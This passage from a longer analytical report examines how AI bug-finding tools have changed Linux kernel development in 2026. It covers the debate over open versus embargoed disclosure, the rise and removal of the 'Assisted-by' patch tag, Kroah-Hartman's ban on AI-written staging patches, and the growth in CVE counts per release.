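If the overloaded security team would also take a week to get to a private report, reporting openly saves 10 days instead of 3, and *p* only has to exceed about 38 percent. So the case for openness depends on how many attackers already use the same tools and how long private handling delays the fix.

Duplicates are the best available evidence on the first point, but they are inconclusive. Tarreau told Peisach that the list had received about one duplicate a day in the previous week. If it was still getting the 5 to 10 reports a day that he estimated in March, only 10 to 20 percent were duplicates. That is far lower than suggested by the guide's claim that AI-found bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers". The true overlap is probably higher, because some people who find bugs, such as criminals, don't report them. Tarreau thought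 criminals might have been using some of these bugs for weeks or months.

The November guide goes further and claims that secrecy "would protect nobody". This is too strong, because an embargo would still protect users from an attacker who hadn't found the bug and was waiting to read the fix. The delays are a better justification, since a team that can't keep up with its private reports leaves every user exposed for longer.

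Keeping the reproducer private reduces the risk somewhat. Tarreau was concerned about "script kiddies", who run other people's attack programs but can't write their own, and who in his view do the most damage. But models can now write some of these programs from a patch, and the agents in *Patch-to-PoC* relied heavily on the patch's written explanation. That is a good reason to leave exploit details out of the public message, though an expert can often work them out from the changed lines.

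The Linux Foundation and a wide range of companies, by contrast, launched a programme called Akrites to keep vulnerabilities confidential until fixes are in use. Corbet doubted that this approach suits bugs found by language models, and thought it might delay fixes. Someone replied that once the easy bugs are gone, access to a leading model will not be enough to find the rest. If so, the harder bugs will stay secret for longer after they are found, strengthening the case for an embargo.

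Kroah-Hartman sees a more basic problem with coordination, which is deciding who should get advance warning. He asked, with a smile, whether the whole world should get it, since so much of the world runs on open-source software.

### The Assisted-by tag

The rules for AI-written patches began when it emerged that a language model had written one of Sasha Levin's patches and that the maintainer who accepted it hadn't known. Levin described his work with language models in a June 2025 talk, which Corbet (2025) covered in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*.

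The developers then argued about how to disclose the use of tools in writing patches, as *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) recounts. David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag for patches made by any tool, including older ones that rewrite code automatically. Levin preferred "Co-developed-by", which kernel developers already used for human co-authors. David Hildenbrand and others suggested "Assisted-by", which doesn't treat the software as an author.

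Supporters wanted the tag for different reasons. Kees Cook thought it would help if developers ever needed to find every patch that a particular tool had made. Steven Rostedt wanted to spot patterns in a tool's mistakes, and Laurent Pinchart was thinking of copyright claims. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information matters only during review, and that keeping it in the permanent record "is just free advertising".

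Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes wanted the project to decide whether it accepted AI-written patches at all before it dealt with the tag. Another project, QEMU, had essentially banned them. Cook thought a ban would be unenforceable. Mark Brown expected people to use the tools anyway, so he preferred to encourage them to be open about it.

The maintainers reached a consensus at their annual summit in December 2025. Levin turned it into a short document (*docs*). Corbet waited for objections, wrote that "nobody screamed," and applied it. The document was released with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The document asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the model's name and version.

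The document makes the person who submits a patch fully responsible for it. Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the sender certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to contribute the code. An AI tool must never add that line. The sender has to review all the generated code, check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and add the line themselves.

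This gives maintainers someone to question, which is what Al Viro asked for in 2025. It helps less with copyright, because a contributor usually can't tell whether a model has copied its code from somewhere. Corbet pointed out that the contributor can judge this no better than the maintainer can.

In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with the single word "LLM", because naming the model was free advertising, an objection Kicinski had raised a year earlier. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, was nervous about setting such a policy himself and asked for opinions. He noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before merging patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that a tool could instead record how the contributor had used it, such as for design or tests.

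The shorter form was in the documentation by September. In October, as Posch reported, the project dropped the requirement, and the November version of the Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on attribution. Cook's reason for wanting a tag had already stopped applying in July, since nobody can trace a particular model's patches if the tag only reads "LLM". Kroah-Hartman had wanted a tag so he would know when to review a patch differently, and the shorter form was enough for that. Now he has to ask or guess, unless the contributor tells him.

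### Kroah-Hartman's ban in the staging directory

While the tag was still compulsory, some newcomers ignored it. In July 2026 a contributor sent Kroah-Hartman 61 patches for a wireless driver in the staging directory, and later admitted using a model for refactoring ideas, some of the explanations and part of the code. Kroah-Hartman replied that the documentation required the contributor to disclose this in the patches.

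About three weeks later, on 3 August, he announced that he would reject staging patches written with a model's help. According to Linux Magazine's *News*, he said the directory is full of simple cleanup work that lets new developers learn the process "in a safe and friendly way", and that anyone who has a model do that work is "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose".

He made one exception, for a security fix that the contributor has tested on the actual hardware. Taken literally, the exception conflicts with the threat model, under which no bug in a staging driver counts as a security bug. He was probably using "security" loosely, for any fault that a model might flag as dangerous. The testing requirement is the harder one to meet, because many staging drivers control devices that few people own.

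A staging cleanup is worth little to users. Its main value is that a newcomer learns how to prepare a patch, explain it and respond to criticism. If Kroah-Hartman only wanted tidier code, he could run a model over the directory himself. So the ban doesn't conflict with the AI-assisted patches he had spent the spring sending other maintainers. Those were valuable because they fixed bugs, and it didn't much matter how he had found them.

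Testing also connects the two positions. Kroah-Hartman could test his own first patches on virtual machines, and he had decades of experience to help him judge the results. A beginner who uses an AI model but doesn't have the device can't check whether a driver change works, so the maintainer has to do it. In July 2025 Kroah-Hartman recommended staging to people who wanted a kernel contribution for their résumés, and they can now get one with an AI model without learning anything.

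Readers of Kroah-Hartman's post disagreed about whether the ban was strong enough. One wanted to extend it to the whole kernel, with a person rewriting anything a model produced. Another doubted that it would deter people who had no interest in staying, since they could keep trying until he missed an AI-written patch. Kroah-Hartman answered that it is "very obvious" when a newcomer is using a model. He didn't say how often he has been wrong, and he wouldn't know about the patches that fooled him.

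## What the counts of fixed kernel bugs show

If AI tools are finding real bugs, the number of fixes in the kernel should rise, and it has. On 28 August 2026, Kroah-Hartman posted a graph of CVEs by release as a preview of his September talk at Kernel Recipes in Paris. It shows around 500 CVEs per release between 6.9 and 6.19, more than 1,000 in 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2. Tom's Hardware estimated that 7.3 could exceed 2,000 at that pace.

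### The figures for 7.3 and 7.4

The graph is an image, and people have read different numbers from it. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts 7.0 at roughly 1,200 and 7.2 at nearly 2,000. The 7.2 figure has probably grown since, because that version was only about two weeks old when Kroah-Hartman posted the graph, and CVEs lag behind the fixes.

The graph stops at 7.2, so the figure for 7.3 is an estimate. Kroah-Hartman said at Kernel Recipes that the project was fixing 33 CVEs a day, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026). Version 7.3 took nine weeks, so at that rate its total would come to 2,079 CVE fixes (33 × 63 days), about four times the old level.

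Linux 7.4 was still in testing at the start of December and has no final count, but it already has a record number of commits (individual changes to the kernel). Phoronix, a site that tracks kernel development, counted the commits in each merge window, and Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reprints its figures. The totals for whole releases come from LWN, except the 7.3 total, which comes from Vaughan-Nichols's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (2026).

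| Release | CVEs fixed | Commits in the merge window | Commits in the whole release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.15 | About 500 | 13,568 | 14,612 |
| 7.0 | Over 1,000 | 12,468 | 14,251 |
| 7.1 | Over 1,000 | 13,963 | – |
| 7.2 | Over 1,500 | 14,395 | – |
| 7.3 | About 2,000 (estimate) | 16,267 | 18,765 |
| 7.4 | In testing | 19,671 | In testing |

Kroah-Hartman's yearly totals are harder to use. On 30 November he posted a table with 9,787 CVEs for 2026 and 2,667 for 2025, a 3.7-fold rise with a month still to go. But his slides for the Fintech Open Source Foundation gave a rate of 100 CVEs a week for 2025, or about 5,200 for the year. By that figure, the 2026 rate is only about double. The two 2025 figures may differ because every CVE number contains a year, and the team may have given many of the numbers it assigned in 2025 an earlier year because the fixes were older. The graph avoids this problem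 by sorting CVEs by release.

### Old bugs or new ones

The Russian news item *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (unclestephen, 2026) reports that a reader asked Kroah-Hartman whether the graph showed CVEs that developers had fixed or CVEs in newly added code, and he answered "Fixed". So 7.2 fixes 1,500 vulnerabilities that earlier versions contained, rather than having 1,500 more than 7.1.

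The size of the rise in fixes makes it unlikely that developers started adding more bugs in 2025 and are now repairing them. The 7.2 merge window was only about 9 percent larger than the average for 6.15 to 6.19, while the CVE count tripled. For worse code to explain the increase, each change would have to carry nearly three times as many vulnerabilities as before.

The age of the bugs is also evidence against this explanation. Kroah-Hartman wrote under the graph that version 5.15 had, "for some reason", introduced more of them than any other release. That version came out in October 2021 and added a new driver for Windows disks and ksmbd, where both he and Heelan found bugs. Older releases tend to rank higher because people have had more time to find bugs in them. Even so, a top-ranked release that is nearly five years old doesn't suggest a sudden fall in code quality. The best-known individual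 bugs are older still, such as the NFS bug from 2003 and Copy Fail from 2017.

Broader assignment of CVEs is a more serious possibility. *Automated kernel CVE backports* (Wilson, 2026), a talk proposal from Red Hat, dates the surge to February 2024, when the kernel project began to assign its own CVE numbers. That change explains why the count was as high as 500, but not why it doubled two years later, after eleven fairly flat releases under the same policy.

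The team could have become more willing to assign CVEs without changing its policy. The number of CVEs was equal to about 4 percent of the number of merge-window commits in 6.15 and about 10 percent in 7.2. Reports written by AI tools tend to describe dramatic consequences, as Tarreau has complained, and a reviewer who reads that a bug might let an attacker in may be more likely to vote for a CVE. To test this, the team could take 200 fixes from 2025 and 200 from 2026, remove the explanations and have the same people vote on them all. Greater willingness to assign CVEs may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because reports to the private list multiplied at the same time.

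The remaining explanation is more or better searching of old code. Kroah-Hartman hinted at this when he joked that some random tools had "got a bit better in finding bugs". A few CVE entries record it directly, including four for Intel's i915 graphics driver that credit AI-assisted static analysis. Intel's security staff confirmed those bugs.

Four entries can't show how much of the rise is due to AI, though, and Kroah-Hartman's table doesn't separate CVEs by how people found them. The "Assisted-by" tags don't show AI's share either. LWN counted 31 commits with the tag in 7.0, about 0.2 percent, and 105 among more than 12,000 waiting for 7.1, and many contributors were clearly leaving the tag out. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* proposed using the kernel's disclosure rules to settle the question. But the tag discloses help with writing a patch,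 so someone who finds a bug with a model and fixes it by hand may have no reason to add one.

The evidence that AI caused the increase is therefore the timing and what maintainers saw arriving. Together these make AI by far the most likely cause, but nobody can say whether AI tools found half of the extra bugs or nearly all of them.

### What Torvalds said about release sizes

Torvalds noticed the extra patches months before Kroah-Hartman published his graph. He called the third test version of 7.0 "a bit busier than I'd like", according to LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.0-rc3* (2026). In LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026), he suspected that the larger than usual flow of patches that began in 7.0 was continuing, "probably due to AI tooling".

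The total for 7.0 doesn't support him, because that release had slightly fewer commits than 6.15. The increase came after the merge window, when Torvalds should be receiving only fixes. Excluding the merge window, there were about 1,040 commits for 6.15, 1,780 for 7.0 and 2,500 for 7.3. These figures are rough because the totals leave out merge commits, which only join two lines of development, and Phoronix may have included them. But a counting difference is unlikely to explain a 70 percent increase by 7.0, in the weeks Torvalds was complaining about.

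By August Torvalds was calling this the "new normal". The last test version of 7.2 should have been quiet, but it had more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. He attributed many of them to review by AI tools. TechRadar notes that people write the fixes, so an "AI fix" in his announcements often means a fix for a bug that an AI tool found.

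Version 7.3 set records for commits, with 18,765, and for developers, with 3,021. Files describing AMD's new graphics hardware and their accompanying code, which had nothing to do with bugs, made up about a third of the first test version's patch. Torvalds thought the rest looked fairly normal. The hardware files add many lines but few commits, so they don't explain the record number of commits.

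On 8 November, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that AI fixes had again driven much of the work and that he would stop saying so, because "we can just take it for granted". Even so, the biggest block of changes in that release candidate came from Coccinelle, an older tool that rewrites code by fixed rules.

In the same message, Torvalds was hopeful about BPF, relaying Starovoitov's view that fixes were coming in faster than new bug reports. He didn't say who or what wrote the fixes, but Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* turned his remark into a claim that BPF had more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

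The difference matters because the number of new reports may not have fallen. For example, if a subsystem has 200 open reports and receives 50 more each week, developers who fix 60 a week will clear the backlog in 20 weeks, even though reports keep arriving at the same rate. Starovoitov wrote 40 of the patches in that test version, about a dozen of which were tests, so part of the improvement may be due to one developer's hard work.

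### How serious the bugs are

In March Kroah-Hartman described AI-found bugs as tiny, and most of the CVEs since then seem to fit that description. According to Phoronix, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), they are most often lower-priority faults, many in old or obscure drivers. Phoronix gives no breakdown, so this is only an impression.

Kroah-Hartman counted one batch himself. He obtained the raw data behind a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities, and he presented the results at Kernel Recipes. Rupture Brief Tech, drawing on LWN's account of the talk, gives these figures:

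| What the report turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A crash with no further detail | 24 |
| Not a bug | 14 |
| Based on invented data | 3 |
| A real bug that somebody had already fixed | 15 |
| A real bug that still needed attention | 26 |

The numbers add up to 82, which Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' poor arithmetic. Six of the last 26 were duplicates. Of the remaining 20, seven required a malicious disk image, which the threat model excludes. After he removed everything outside the threat model, 10 fixes were left. The kernel merges slightly more than ten patches an hour, so he estimated that the whole batch equaled about an hour of the community's work.

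That comparison treats all patches as equal, but one of the 10 fixes could close a hole that gives an attacker full control of the machine, while an hour's worth of ordinary patches might tidy comments and add support for a laptop's volume keys. The data do support his explanation of how models work, because Mythos had started from old fixes and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere.

Several kernel vulnerabilities disclosed that spring did not have tiny effects. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag each gave an attacker root (full administrator's control) on the major Linux distributions, according to headlines linked from *Rust Will Save Linux from AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*. Fragnesia also let a local user gain privileges. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown quotes a user, Artem Tashkinov, who added a fourth vulnerability, a race condition in ptrace, which debuggers use to inspect other programs.

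The link to AI is clear only for Copy Fail, which Lee found with Theori's tool. That one case shows that AI tools can find very serious kernel bugs. Lee reported it in the same week as the March interviews, and Kroah-Hartman may not have known about it when he spoke. His description is defensible if it refers to the size of the mistake or to the typical find, but it proved wrong within weeks as a description of the risk.

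A low share of serious bugs is also less reassuring as the total grows. If one CVE in 1,000 were as bad as Copy Fail, 500 CVEs per release would mean one such bug about every 18 weeks, and 2,000 per release would mean one every four or five weeks.

Severity labels are also largely inconclusive. Torvalds saw nothing particularly scary in the last test version of 7.2, but Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* lists several critical and high-severity fixes to hardware monitoring in it. There was also a race condition in memory management that led to a use-after-free.

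### What it costs distributions

In July, the kernel team surprised the people who have to install these fixes by publishing 432 CVEs in about 31 hours, on top of more than 40 earlier in the month (Schaumann, 2026, *432 Linux kernel CVEs*). At 33 a day, 432 CVEs is 13 days' worth, so the team was probably clearing a backlog of fixes that needed CVE numbers rather than reacting to a burst of discoveries. David Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on its CVEs, replied that such a volume was expected.

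Schaumann complained that nobody can decide one by one which of these changes to install. At the current rate, an administrator who spent five minutes on each CVE would need 2¾ hours a day. He argued that asking a language model to sort them doesn't solve the problem, because it might pick out a dozen urgent ones today and another 25 soon afterwards. The obvious alternative is to install every stable update, and Kroah-Hartman said at Kernel Recipes that people who don't update are a bigger problem than faster attacks.

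Frequent updates cause problems of their own. Tashkinov complained that 7.0.4, 7.0.5 and 7.0.7 had come out within days of each other, partly to repair incomplete fixes and bugs that earlier fixes had caused. A company that tests each kernel for a week before installing it can't keep up.

Distributions do some of this work for their users. In September Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, announced that it was moving its kernel updates to a single two-week cycle. On its blog, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical attributed the change to both AI-driven discovery and the kernel team's broad use of CVEs. A fix that is ready at a random point in a two-week cycle waits a week on average, so Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a bug's disclosure.

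The workarounds may matter more than the faster cycle. On his August slides, Kroah-Hartman gave the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026, but he listed no source for them there. A negative figure means attackers typically have a working attack before the flaw is public, so even an instant update would come too late for some users. Rupture Brief Tech gives the 2026 figure as plus seven days, which would give Canonical's users roughly an even chance of getting the fix first.

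Kroah-Hartman recommended that administrators not give untrusted users CAP_NET_ADMIN, the permission to configure networking, because it lets them reach a great deal of kernel code. This general precaution works against bugs nobody has announced yet.

Contracts require Red Hat to deliver some fixes within a set number of days, depending on severity. Wilson writes that the company got no matching increase in kernel developers when the number of CVEs rose, and that it is automating the work of adapting fixes to its older kernels. This work is hard to automate because a fix that is correct in the newest kernel can be wrong in an older one where the surrounding code differs.

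### A rough 18 months

Kroah-Hartman ended his August slides with a forecast: "It's going to be a rough 18 months". Counted from the talk, that runs to February 2028. He gave no calculation for the 18-month figure. Another slide described the situation as the bill for decades of underinvestment, which implies that the problem can eventually be resolved.

Kroah-Hartman's two historical comparisons suggest different outcomes. Y2K, the effort to repair programs that stored years as two digits, had a fixed deadline and then ended, while fuzzers and static analysers have kept finding bugs since they were introduced.

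The age of the bugs supports Tarreau's suspicion that developers are working through a backlog of old bugs, which should eventually shrink. BPF may be the first part of the kernel where they are getting ahead of the bugs. Maintainers are also deleting code that attracts reports but has hardly any users. TechSpot reports that they removed a batch of old drivers and the subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone standard. In Linux 7.3 they removed FreeVxFS, which reads disks from 1990s Unix systems. Its maintainer thought it had become mainly a target for automated bug checkers.

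Suppose developers now fix 2,000 vulnerabilities in each release and add 500 findable ones, the number they used to fix per release. The stock of findable vulnerabilities then shrinks by 1,500 per release. Developers would clear it within the forecast eighteen months, or between eight and nine releases, if it started at about 13,000. If new code instead adds 1,000 per release, clearing the same stock would take about 27 months.

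There are good reasons to expect the higher figure. The 7.4 merge window added nearly half a million lines of code, and models wrote some of the new patches. Fixes can introduce bugs too. At Kernel Recipes, Kroah-Hartman advised maintainers to assume that half of all AI-written patches are wrong, up from his earlier estimate of a third. AI review should catch some of these mistakes, but far from all.

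Better tools could also make more bugs findable, as a later scan did for curl. Kroah-Hartman told his audience to ignore the "model of tomorrow" and fix the bugs they find today. That is sensible advice for a maintainer, but future models are the main thing that could make his forecast wrong.

Kroah-Hartman wrote in early September that nothing had slowed down, even in old subsystems that should be stable. The tools will probably find fewer easy, repeated mistakes within a couple of years, while each stronger model will probably find a smaller batch of harder ones. If so, a growing share of "Fixes:" tags should point to changes only a release or two old as the old bugs run out. If in 2028 the tags still point mostly to code from 2021 or earlier, the tools will have kept finding old bugs faster than Kroah-Hartman expected.
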